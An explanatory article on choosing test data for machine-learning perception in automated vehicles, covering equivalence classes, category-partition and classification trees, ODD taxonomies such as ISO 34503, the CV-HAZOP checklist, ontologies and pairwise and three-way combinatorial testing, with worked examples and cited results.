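# Testing machine-learning perception by semantic attributes and their t-way combinations

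## How perception inputs are divided into attributes, values and cells

Testing by semantic attributes is a way of choosing test data for machine-learning systems that interpret images or other sensor readings. Engineers describe each input by properties that people can name, such as the weather, the time of day or the pose of a pedestrian, then check that their test images cover the combinations that matter. The technique developed from software testing methods that date from the 1980s and 1990s. Much of the published work on it concerns cars and trains.

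A perception function is the component that turns sensor data into a description of the scene. It may classify, detect or segment. A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as cat or dog. A detector draws a box round each object it finds and labels the box. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for instance as road, sky or person. In current systems the perception function is usually a neural network, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing rules.

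### Equivalence classes in ordinary software

Testers can't run a program on every possible input, so they sort the inputs into groups and try one or a few from each. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), calls these groups equivalence partitions, also known as equivalence classes. The tester expects the program to process all members of a class in the same way. If one member exposes a defect, any other should too, so one test per class should be enough.

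A tax calculator suits the method well. For 2026 to 2027, the British government's *Income Tax rates and allowances for current and previous tax years* gives a basic rate of 20% on income up to £37,700 after allowances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, then 40% up to £125,140 and 45% above that. These bands give a tester three classes of valid input. If a programmer typed 4% instead of 40%, the tax on every income in the middle band would be wrong, and a single test at £50,000, where the correct tax is £12,460, would reveal the mistake. The tester would probably also test £37,700 and £37,701, because programmers make more errors at boundaries.

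Images don't come divided into equivalence classes. A one-megapixel colour camera produces three million numbers per frame, each between 0 and 255, and the requirement "detect pedestrians" doesn't specify which of those arrays show a pedestrian. If engineers could write down a rule for that, they would have little reason to train a network. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, name the lack of a specification as one of the obvious concerns in formally verifying such networks. They still have a practical reason to want equivalence classes, because ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, highly recommends analysing them when deriving test cases.

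The programs also differ. A tax calculator probably has a branch of code for each band, so the tester's classes roughly match the program's own divisions, but a trained network has no such branches to compare with. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog. No one can find and fix a line of code that caused the error, because the network consists of many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows.

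### Categories, choices and trees

The classes therefore have to come from people's knowledge of the scene, and testers already had a procedure for building classes from named properties. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, observed that testers had partitioned inputs since the earliest days of computing but lacked a systematic way to do it. In their method, the tester reads the specification carefully, marks each phrase that describes how the program behaves with respect to some characteristic of its input or surroundings, and records that characteristic as a category. The tester then splits each category into choices, which are sets of similar values, and writes down which choices cannot occur together. A tool then generates the remaining combinations of choices.

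Ostrand and Balcer's worked example is a command called find, which prints the lines of a file that contain a given pattern. The specification yields seven categories, including the length of the pattern, whether it is in quotation marks, and how often it occurs in the file. Each category has two to four choices, which gives 1,944 combinations. Many are impossible, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, and rules against contradictory choices reduce the number to 678. Ostrand and Balcer then marked four choices as errors, each needing only one test whatever the other inputs are, which left 125. They judged that three more choices also needed only one test each, which reduced the total to 40.

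The cut to 678 follows from the meanings of the words, but the later cuts depend on beliefs about the program, such as that a missing file produces the same error message whatever pattern the user typed. A programmer can defend that belief by pointing to the code. It is hard to see how anyone could defend a similar belief about a neural network, such as that fog has the same effect on a detector whatever the pedestrian is wearing.

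Ostrand and Balcer also distinguished a combination of choices, which they called a test frame, from the test case that a tester makes from it by picking an actual pattern and file. Making the test case is trivial for text but is most of the difficulty for images.

When applied to 91 procedures of a programming environment written in Ada, the method produced 1,022 test cases and exposed 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the same system and found 19 more implementation faults, so the partition-based tests had missed about a third of the 58 known faults. Without a rival method run on the same code, it's impossible to say whether that rate is good or poor.

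In 1993 Grimm and Grochtmann gave the idea a graphical form, the classification-tree method. The tester draws each relevant aspect of the input as a branch and its possible classes as leaves, then combines leaves into test cases. These trees are unrelated to the decision trees of machine learning, which are trained models. A later paper on the method, *Test Case Design Using Classification Trees*, mentions successful trials in various divisions of Daimler-Benz. Perception testing divides inputs in a similar way. Wiesbrock, who models the surroundings of automatic trains, says that listing entities and their characteristics is very similar to partition testing and classification trees.

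### Attributes, values and cells

In perception testing, an attribute is a property of an input that people can name and label, such as weather or pose. It corresponds to a category in Ostrand and Balcer's terminology and to a factor or parameter in combinatorial testing. Each attribute has a finite set of values, such as dry, wet and icy for road state. A cell is the set of all inputs with a given combination of values, one for each attribute. Constraints exclude combinations that are impossible or out of scope. The attributes, values and constraints together form the domain model.

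Cheng and colleagues put this formally. Each attribute is a function *C*ᵢ that takes a data point *d*, such as an image, and returns a whole number standing for one of the values. With *n* attributes, every image has a row of values

*C*(*d*) = (*C*₁(*d*), …, *C*ₙ(*d*)),

and two images are equivalent exactly when their rows are equal. A constraint is a logical formula over the entries of the row. In their toy example the data are points in a cube with sides of length 3, and each of three attributes is one coordinate rounded down to 0, 1 or 2. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. Six data points turn out to occupy just three of them. If a constraint permits the first attribute to be 0 only when the second is 2, six cells disappear and 21 remain.

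Every function must return exactly one value for every image, a requirement that the notation makes easy to overlook. Rounding a coordinate always meets it, but a photograph that shows an adult and a child together has no single value for "type of road user", and a street can be wet on one side and dry on the other. The modeller has to settle such cases by convention, perhaps by defining the attribute for one chosen pedestrian. Otherwise the cells overlap, which ISTQB forbids for equivalence partitions. Testing at boundaries worked well on the tax bands, but it requires ordered classes, so testers cannot use it for pedestrian, jogger and cyclist, which have no natural order.

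### A child at an intersection

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch built a small domain model of this kind in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). They started from a scene used by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, in its tests on protecting vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. In the scene, a child illegally crosses the road in front of an approaching car at an intersection with traffic lights. The intersection stays fixed, and ten attributes describe what may vary, seven for the visual surroundings and three for the road user.

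| Attribute | Number of values | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of day | 4 | morning, day, evening, night |
| Haze or fog | 2 | no, yes |
| Street condition | 5 | dry, wet, icy and snow among them |
| Sky | 3 | cloudy and clear among them |
| Rain | 2 | no, yes |
| Reflection on road | 2 | no, yes |
| Shadow on road | 2 | no, yes |
| Type of road user | 2 | adult, child |
| Pose of road user | 3 | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
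| Contrast of road user to background | 2 | low, high |

The number of cells is the product of the middle column, 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 11,520. Gladisch and colleagues then add the constraint that a wet or icy street always shows a reflection. This removes every cell that pairs one of those two street conditions (out of five) with "no reflection" (one value out of two). These cells are a fifth of the total, or 2,304, so 9,216 remain.

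They offer this constraint only as an illustration, and the figure of 9,216 reflects the model more than real roads. A stricter modeller might also rule out rain on a dry street, which would remove another 1,152 cells. But a street can still be dry in the first minute of a shower, and forbidding the combination would hide its absence from anyone who later checks the test set. Other constraints come from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system's makers intend it to work, rather than from physics. If the makers exclude night driving, for example, that removes a quarter of the cells.

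An abstract test case combines one value from each row of the table, before anyone has found or made an image to match. It is the same thing as the test frame of 1988. Gladisch and colleagues give this example for their scene: time of day, day; haze or fog, no; street condition, dry; sky, cloudy; rain, no; reflection on road, no; shadow on road, yes; type of road user, child; pose, pedestrian; contrast to background, high. This test case corresponds to exactly one of the 9,216 cells. To run it, engineers must synthesise or record a matching image.

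Two photographs can be equivalent by the formal definition even when few people would expect them to be equally easy for a detector. In one, a girl of about five in a red coat stands in the middle of the lane, eight metres from the camera and facing it, with a pale concrete wall behind her. She takes up a third of the height of the frame. In the other, taken at the same intersection, a boy of twelve in a black tracksuit is sixty metres away, walking out from behind a parked van. Only his head, one shoulder and one leg are visible against the side of a white lorry, and together they cover a few dozen pixels. The photographs are equivalent because both show a dry street by day under a cloudy sky, with a shadow on the road, no fog, rain or reflection, and a child on foot who stands out clearly from the background.

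Adding distance, occlusion and clothing as attributes, with three values each, would put the girl and the boy in different cells, but it would also increase the number of cells from 9,216 to 248,832, assuming no new constraints. Each cell would still hold an unlimited number of photographs that differ in ways the attributes don't capture. The number of cells grows steeply in realistic models. Gladisch and colleagues' separate model of the road and its lanes has fifteen attributes and about 1.8 × 10¹² cells.

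A trillion cells are too many to test, so testers have to choose among them. They usually use a covering array, a comparatively small set of tests in which every allowed combination of a few values appears at least once.

Whichever cells testers choose, they also have to decide what a correct result on one image proves about the others in its cell. Ostrand and Balcer recount an earlier idea of Weyuker and Ostrand, who called a class revealing if the program handles either all its members correctly or all of them incorrectly, so one test is enough. But showing that a class is revealing, and that one member passes, amounts to proving the program correct on the whole class, which is seldom possible even for ordinary code. For a perception model, testers generally have to rely on the uniformity assumption, that the model behaves alike on all inputs in a cell. The assumption would be wrong if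 a detector found a girl in a red coat but missed a boy behind a van in the same cell.

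## Operating-condition taxonomies and hazard checklists as sources of attributes

The engineers at Bosch chose their ten attributes by studying one scene, a child crossing at an intersection. Another team might have left out shadows or added the colour of the child's clothes. Testers can start from a published list instead of relying on what a few colleagues think of. For road scenes, they can use a taxonomy of the conditions in which an automated vehicle may have to drive, or a checklist of things that make images hard to interpret.

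### PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

A taxonomy of operating conditions is a tree of attributes from which a vehicle's makers pick the ones that describe the vehicle's ODD. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out such a tree for BSI, the British standards body, which published it as PAS 1883. Its content informed an international standard, ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published in August 2023. BSI withdrew the first edition of PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025, according to its catalogue page, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). According to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), the replacement is a guide to applying ISO 34503, with further examples and without the material that the ISO standard had superseded.

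The ISO tree has three main branches. Scenery elements are fixed, such as junctions, school zones and the drivable area. ISO further divides the drivable area into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. Environmental conditions comprise weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself. Some of the smallest branches can go into a domain model almost unchanged. For example, ISO lists clear, blurred, temporary and no marking for lane markings, which gives an attribute with four values.

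*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) criticises both bodies for calling these trees ODD taxonomies. It treats them as descriptions of the operational domain, meaning the conditions that exist in the world, regardless of what any particular vehicle can handle. The distinction is useful to a tester because the taxonomy supplies attributes and candidate values, and the ODD then supplies constraints. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, so the tester removes every cell that combines rain with a speed above 40 km/h.

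A short ODD description can commit a vehicle's makers to a lot of testing, because under ISO's rule, including a general attribute also includes everything beneath it in the tree. Makers who write only "rainfall" have therefore promised that the vehicle can drive through a cloudburst. If it can only handle light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, they should specify that.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents templates for the ISO taxonomy, written in a configuration language from Apple, that let software check parts of an ODD automatically. The template for scenery allows lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres and speed limits of up to 30, so the program rejects an ODD with a limit of 31. To turn a permitted range into test values, someone still has to decide whether lanes between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide should count as one value or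 several.

### From a rainfall rate to test values

Khastgir's 2020 edition has numerical bands for several kinds of weather and light. Users may choose different ones for rain, wind and cloud.

| Condition | Bands |
| --- | --- |
| Rainfall | light, under 2.5 mm/h; moderate, 2.5–7.6; heavy, 7.6–50; violent, 50–100; cloudburst, over 100 |
| Snowfall | light, visibility over 1 km; moderate, 0.5–1 km; heavy, under 0.5 km |
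| Ambient light | day, over 2,000 lux; low light, 1–2,000; night, under 1 |
| Cloud cover, in eighths of the sky | clear, 0–1; few clouds, 1–2; scattered, 3–4; broken, 5–7; overcast, 8 |
| Wind | 13 steps of the Beaufort scale, from calm (up to 0.2 m/s) to hurricane force (32.7 m/s or more) |

These bands need some correction before they can define cells. A sky with one eighth cloud cover is both "clear" and "few clouds", and a rate of exactly 7.6 mm/h is both moderate and heavy rain. Dry weather also counts as light rain, because zero is less than 2.5 mm/h.

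Khastgir's examples include the ODD of the Capri project, which ran a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. This ODD permits rain of up to 10 mm/h. To turn that limit into test values, a tester would add a value for no rain, assign 7.6 mm/h to the heavy band, and end that band at 10 mm/h. The attribute then has four values: no rain, more than zero but less than 2.5 mm/h, 2.5 to just under 7.6, and 7.6 to 10. Since ISO recommends testing across the boundary of the ODD and outside it, the tester might add a fifth value for rain above 10 mm/h, to check that the system recognises that it should not be driving.

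The Bosch model had only two values for rain and 9,216 cells. Four values would double the number of cells to 18,432, and the full set of five bands plus "no rain" would triple it to 27,648. With "no rain" and "no snow" added, the whole table gives 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 13 = 4,680 combinations of weather and light, before any attributes for roads or pedestrians are included. Leaving out wind, which probably matters more to steering than to a camera, reduces these to 360. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) drops both wind and temperature and uses single letters for broad classes, such as D for vehicles that need dry conditions and R for those that can also handle rain and wet roads but not frost.

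It is hard to say which of these numbers is right. The limits of 2.5 and 7.6 mm are almost exactly a tenth and three tenths of an inch, which suggests they came from weather reporting, not from measurements of how rain affects a detector. If a detector's accuracy fell sharply at 5 mm/h, the moderate band would mix easy images with hard ones. The illumination bands similarly group a lamp-lit street at night, which typically receives about 10 lux, with dusk, whereas Bosch's "evening" and "night" would separate the two. Engineers could measure accuracy over the whole range and put the thresholds where it changes, but they might have to move the thresholds for the next model.

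Even well-chosen bands help only if engineers can tell which one an image belongs to. Khastgir requires users to state the period and area over which they averaged the rainfall, such as one minute at a rain gauge, and warns that the rate at the vehicle may briefly be much higher. A camera frame takes a small fraction of a second, so the averaged rate may put an image in the wrong band.

Artificial rain is not much easier to label. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at two test facilities. A setting of 50 mm/h produced about 31 mm/h at one, and a setting of 101 mm/h produced about 83 mm/h at the other. An engineer relying on the setting at the second facility would label the images "cloudburst" when the rain was only "violent". Xia and colleagues also measured an artificial rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found it uneven.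 The two paths they judged best for testing had equivalent rainfall of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h, on either side of the Capri limit of 10 mm/h.

### The six-layer model

In 2021, Scholtes and colleagues published a different way of organizing descriptions of road scenes, the six-layer model. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) uses the model to plan a perception dataset for trucks and trams in Darmstadt, Germany. For each layer, it rates how much information existing datasets contain and how easily a team can plan to record what is missing.

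| Layer | Nearest ISO branch | Information in existing datasets | Ease of planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | scenery | high | very high |
| 2. Roadside structures | scenery | medium | high |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | scenery | low | low |
| 4. Dynamic objects | dynamic elements | very high | low |
| 5. Environmental conditions | environmental conditions | medium | medium |
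| 6. Digital information | environmental conditions (connectivity) | low | high |

Grouping attributes into layers does not change the number of cells, which depends only on the attributes and values at the ends of the branches. It does help with planning, because a recording team controls some layers more than others. The team can find roundabouts on a map, but it cannot schedule when a cyclist will appear or look up next month's roadworks in a database.

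Kroth and colleagues searched OpenStreetMap, a public map, and found 33 roundabouts that trucks can use within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt. The routes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, include four. Those four would satisfy a checklist item for "roundabout", although a detector that does well at them could struggle at a tighter one. The 33 are places where the team could record, so the comparison gives little indication of how many roundabout images either dataset will contain.

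The six-layer model mostly leaves out the vehicle that carries the sensors. Kroth and colleagues added the vehicle and the scenarios in a dataset, borrowing from a taxonomy by Mendiboure and colleagues. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists that taxonomy's six categories, which include vehicle capabilities. The vehicle matters for perception because a camera on a truck sits higher than one on a car and records the same street from a different angle.

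### What a camera needs that a vehicle taxonomy lacks

Five of Bosch's ten attributes have close counterparts in Khastgir's taxonomy: time of day, fog, street condition, sky and rain. Contrast between the road user and the background has no close counterpart, and neither does occlusion, which made the boy behind the parked van much harder to see than the girl in the middle of the lane. The taxonomy includes vulnerable road users as a type of traffic, but it has no attribute for whether a person is standing, crouching or lying in the road.

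Unlike rain, contrast and occlusion are relations between an object, its surroundings and the camera's position. A pedestrian in a grey coat may stand out from one direction and be almost invisible against a grey wall from another. A tree that lists objects and conditions separately has no obvious place for such relations, although formal ontologies can represent them. An operator can keep a shuttle in its depot at night or in heavy rain, but can't practically exclude low contrast from the ODD because it depends on things like what pedestrians wear. Testers therefore have to keep low contrast in the model even when the ODD is narrow.

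Khastgir's text mentions glare only in a comment on illumination. A tester could partly reconstruct it from the taxonomy's attributes by combining a low sun in front of the vehicle with a clear sky, but this would miss sunlight reflected in a shop window. Dirt on the lens is a clearer omission. The taxonomy has no attribute for it, and "surface contamination" means leaves, oil, mud or rocks on the road.

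The 2025 guide may fill some of these gaps. The draft's scope, as given in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, adds attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users but doesn't mention cameras. That is reasonable for a document about where and when a vehicle may drive, but a perception tester needs another source for conditions that arise between the object and the image file.

### CV-HAZOP: starting from what can go wrong

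*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) presents a checklist of this kind and adapts hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which safety engineers developed in the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and apply a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of" to every parameter. For each pair of parameter and guide word, they ask what the deviation would mean and what harm it could do. In a chemical plant, "no" applied to "flow" might suggest a blocked pipe.

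Zendel and colleagues replaced the plant with the path that light and data take to a vision algorithm. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and strikes objects, possibly several in turn, before it reaches the camera's optics. The electronics convert it into data, which the algorithm processes. They divided this path into seven locations, counting single objects separately from the relations between objects. The locations had 52 parameters in total, so with 17 guide words the experts had 884 pairs of parameter and guide word to consider.

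Many of the results would be unlikely to come from a list of road conditions. "No" applied to the texture of an object means a blank surface, on which an algorithm can find no reliable points to match. "Spatial periodic" applied to the positions of objects means a regular row of similar things, such as fence posts, which the algorithm may confuse with one another. "Where else" applied to the aperture means light reflecting inside the lens and leaving a ghost image that looks like an object. "Part of" leads to occlusion. Treating the optics as a separate location also gave the analysts a natural place to ask about a dirty lens.

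One pair can yield several entries. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, applying "more" to the number of light sources yields two: the whole image may be overexposed, or there may be too few shadows for an algorithm that relies on them. Other pairs yielded no sensible entries. The final list had 947 entries, and according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer-vision experts worked on it for a year.

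Zendel and colleagues then applied the list to stereo vision. A stereo algorithm matches each point in the left image of a pair with the same point in the right image and works out its distance from the shift between them. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 hazards relevant to this task and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test data alone. They looked for the 289 in three well-known datasets, two of indoor scenes from Middlebury and one of road scenes, KITTI, and outlined examples in the images. Six stereo algorithms then processed the images, and a pixel counted as wrong if its computed shift was off by more than two pixels.

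| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Error rate in outlined areas divided by error rate in whole images, range over six algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 (12%) | 1.15–1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 (20%) | 1.47–1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 (26%) | 1.05–2.23 |

Even the best of the three datasets contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of the hazards present involved too much or too little light, blank surfaces or occlusion. Many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor were missing from all three.

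All 18 error ratios were above 1, so the outlined areas were harder for every algorithm on every dataset. Boxes of the same size at random positions had error rates similar to those of whole images, so the small size of the areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI ratios are less reliable because the laser scanner that measured the true distances there has trouble with some of the same reflective and very dark surfaces, and only 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas had a true value to compare with.

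This is good evidence that the experts could recognise difficult parts of an image. It is weaker evidence for the checklist itself, because no other group of experts marked difficult areas without it. None of the six algorithms was a neural network, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for current detectors.

The list is also too long to use directly as a set of attributes. Making each of the 289 hazards an attribute with the values "present" and "absent" would give the model 2²⁸⁹, or about 10⁸⁷, cells. Zendel and colleagues avoided this by checking for hazards one at a time, so a dataset can score well on their measure without ever combining a blank surface with underexposure. For combinatorial testing, engineers would have to select a few hazards or merge related ones, for example by making overexposure and underexposure two values of one attribute.

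### How to find out that an attribute is missing

Neither kind of list has been proven complete. ISO acknowledges that in all practical cases an ODD definition will fail to cover everything in the real environment. Nine experts worked systematically on the vision checklist for a year but evidently missed some hazards, since the list has grown since its publication. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a 2023 thesis, reports that it has more than 1,000 entries.

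Comparing lists takes little effort and can reveal gaps, such as the mud on the lens, but failures provide more direct evidence of a missing attribute. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in almost every image of one cell, and the few misses all show a person carrying a large umbrella. Carrying a large umbrella is then a good candidate for a new attribute. But someone must have collected images with umbrellas and noticed what the misses had in common, and rare conditions may not turn up until the vehicle is in use.

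Another possibility is to derive the operating conditions from recorded data instead of asking experts to write them down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, represent each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are parameters such as speed or altitude. Each of the *N* points has a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition *x*, they combine these functions into

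α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α_N(*x*)),

which is close to 1 if *x* lies near at least one record, or near enough to many of them. The condition belongs to the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. They set the threshold with records held back for the purpose, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future conditions like those recorded. If there are also records of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows nearby functions until those records are excluded.

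They tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD was already known, with 622,110 records for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either ODD. Christensen and colleagues also point out that the result reflects where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the records stays inside the ODD unless someone has marked it as outside.

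The method works well for finding constraints that experts would struggle to write down, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. It helps much less with a missing attribute, because people choose the coordinates before the calculation starts. If a fleet of cars logs rainfall, light and speed but not the state of the lens, a drive with a clean camera and a drive with a muddy one can produce the same point, and therefore the same value of α.

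## Deriving test cases from an ontology

Engineers often use an ontology, a model of a domain in a formal language that both people and software can read, to describe scenes that are hard to fit into a table of attributes. A dirty lens fits easily into such a table, because the camera has only one lens. Pedestrians are harder to fit in, because a street may contain none, two or a dozen, each in a different pose, and a van may obstruct the view of a boy behind it.

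An ontology has four main parts. Concepts are kinds of thing, such as pedestrian, van and lane. Attributes belong to a concept, so every pedestrian has its own pose. Relations connect things, for example "stands behind" or "is part of". Axioms are rules that always hold. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, give the example that a motorway can have separate speed limits for each lane only if it has at least three lanes in each direction. A particular scene is a list of instances of the concepts, with facts about them. Programs called reasoners check these facts against the axioms and add what follows from them. If a car is to the left of a truck, the reasoner adds that the truck is to the right of the car.

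*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines an ontology for testing as a tuple (*C*, *A*, *D*, ω, *R*, τ, ψ). *C*, *A* and *D* are the sets of concepts, attributes and values, and ω gives each concept its attributes and their possible values. *R* lists the pairs of related concepts, and τ labels each pair as inheritance (a child is a kind of pedestrian) or composition (a scene has pedestrians in it). For each composition, ψ sets the minimum and maximum number of parts, such as zero to two pedestrians per scene. A flat attribute table has no equivalent of ψ. Like the table, however, this definition has no relation for "behind", so the paper records the positions of people and cars as numerical offsets.

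### From concepts to parameters

Combinatorial testing tools accept only a flat list of parameters, each with a finite set of values, plus constraints. Testers therefore have to convert the ontology into this form first. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) presents two algorithms that automate this conversion.

Suppose a scene always contains pedestrian A and may also contain pedestrian B. Each is an adult or a child and is walking or crouching. B is either beside A or in front of A (between A and the camera). The only axiom is that if A is crouching and B is in front, B must be crouching too, because a walking person would hide A completely.

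Flattening gives six parameters: the number of pedestrians, A's type, A's pose, B's type, B's pose and B's position. Each has two values, and B's three parameters also need the value "absent", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations. Many are nonsense, such as an absent pedestrian who is crouching. Two constraints remove these: all of B's parameters must be "absent" if there is one pedestrian, and none may be "absent" if there are two. That leaves 36 combinations. Rewriting the axiom about hiding as a third constraint removes another four. Of the remaining 32, four show A alone and 28 show both pedestrians.

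The tool then looks for a small set of tests. For pairwise coverage, seven are enough:

| Test | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Position of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | child, walking | adult, walking | in front of A |
| 2 | child, walking | child, crouching | beside A |
| 3 | adult, crouching | adult, crouching | beside A |
| 4 | adult, crouching | child, walking | beside A |
| 5 | adult, crouching | child, crouching | in front of A |
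| 6 | adult, walking | absent | absent |
| 7 | child, crouching | absent | absent |

Each row is an abstract test case. To turn test 1 into a scene, an engineer or a script has to choose a street, a distance and clothes, then place an adult between the camera and the child. Klück and colleagues wrote each test as a file in OpenScenario, a format for driving simulators, and ran it. A test failed if the car hit something.

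### What the flat table loses

The seven tests never show a crouching child behind another person. In the ontology this is a description of one child, but the table splits it across three columns, and pairwise testing guarantees only combinations of two values. Testers could instead treat each complete pedestrian as a single value. A then has four values and B has five, including "absent", so pairwise testing needs 20 tests instead of seven to combine each of A's values with each of B's.

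*Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) uses a toy ontology of texts to show how quickly the number of tests grows. A text has one or two sentences, and each sentence has one or two words, from a vocabulary of three, followed by a full stop or a question mark. Pairwise testing of a single sentence gives 15 test sentences. Each of the two sentence positions in a text can then hold any of these 15 or stay empty. Excluding only the empty text leaves 16 × 16 − 1 = 255 tests.

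Flattening also creates duplicates. A walking adult beside a crouching child occupies two cells, because either could be A. Of the 16 cells with two people side by side, only ten describe different scenes, so a dataset containing all ten scenes could appear to lack six cells. Klück and colleagues mostly avoid this by giving the pedestrians different roles, with one crossing from the right and the other from the left.

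A third pedestrian doesn't fit into the table, since the conversion needs a fixed maximum. Raising the maximum adds a lot of complexity if the model records everyone's position relative to everyone else. Ten people require 45 such positions, plus constraints to rule out contradictions, such as A in front of B, B in front of C and C in front of A.

### Motorway scenes and emergency braking

Bagschik and colleagues first combined database entries to describe scenes for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. Many of the scenes were physically impossible or unreasonable because the database held no information about what its entries meant, so they turned to ontologies. Their ontology for German motorways has 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 further rules. A program uses it to build a road, place vehicles on it, and work out which manoeuvres each vehicle could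 perform. For example, a car can change lanes to the left only if there is a lane on that side and no vehicle in it is beside the car or just ahead.

Bagschik and colleagues' program listed all 1,016 scenes possible with three vehicles, three positions per lane, a three-lane motorway and good weather, without flattening the ontology or selecting a sample. It removed duplicates in which identical cars had swapped places, which would have made the list more than three times as long. The ontology also produced 652 road layouts. If each allowed about a thousand scenes, there would be some 650,000 before any change in the weather, which explains why other groups use covering arrays. Bagschik and colleagues generated descriptions of scenes but didn't run them against a driving system, so the work provides no evidence about how many faults such scenes reveal.

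Klück and colleagues ran their tests on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system. Their ontology, based on Euro NCAP test protocols, allows up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They compared the combinatorial tests with random ones and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the tests that came closest to a collision. They distinguished five types of crash: a collision with the vehicle in front, and a frontal and a side collision with each of the two pedestrians.

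| Method | Tests per run | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Three-way | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |
| Random, mean of ten runs | 978 | 39 | 2–4 | 34 | 3–4 |
| Genetic algorithm, mean of ten runs | 897–1,024 | 198 | 2–5 | 397 | 3–4 |

The genetic algorithm found far more crashes, but mostly of the same few types. The combinatorial tests found a greater variety, although the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The type that pairwise testing missed on system 1 occurred in only two of the 21,418 three-way tests, and random testing also found it once in 9,780 attempts. The clearest difference is in frontal collisions with the second pedestrian on system 2. Three-way testing produced 286 and pairwise testing produced one, while the genetic algorithm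 and random testing produced none in ten runs.

Both prototypes included a module for detecting objects ahead, but the ontology had no attributes for light or weather, so the results provide little evidence about cameras. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (2022), by Herrmann, Witt and colleagues from Bosch, Valeo, Understand AI and Stellantis, addresses perception more directly. It proposes a method for building an ontology that includes features likely to matter to a neural network, and uses it to create a synthetic test dataset for a scene similar to Euro NCAP's. One of the group, Heinzemann, had also worked on the Bosch model with ten attributes.

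### Scene graphs

An alternative is to keep the relations and measure coverage on graphs. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo et al., 2024) converts each sensor input into a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are spatial relations between them. Images with the same graph count as the same situation. The list of situations therefore comes from the data, and a scene can contain any number of cars. In simulation with camera-based vehicles, S3C distinguished the classes of input that cause failures better than existing techniques did. Trials on public datasets also revealed shortcomings.

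People still decide how detailed the graphs should be. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues) describes a later tool that generates scene graphs from the CARLA driving simulator and lets the user adjust their precision. Using more distance bands, for example, would increase the number of distinct graphs and so lower the coverage for the same images.

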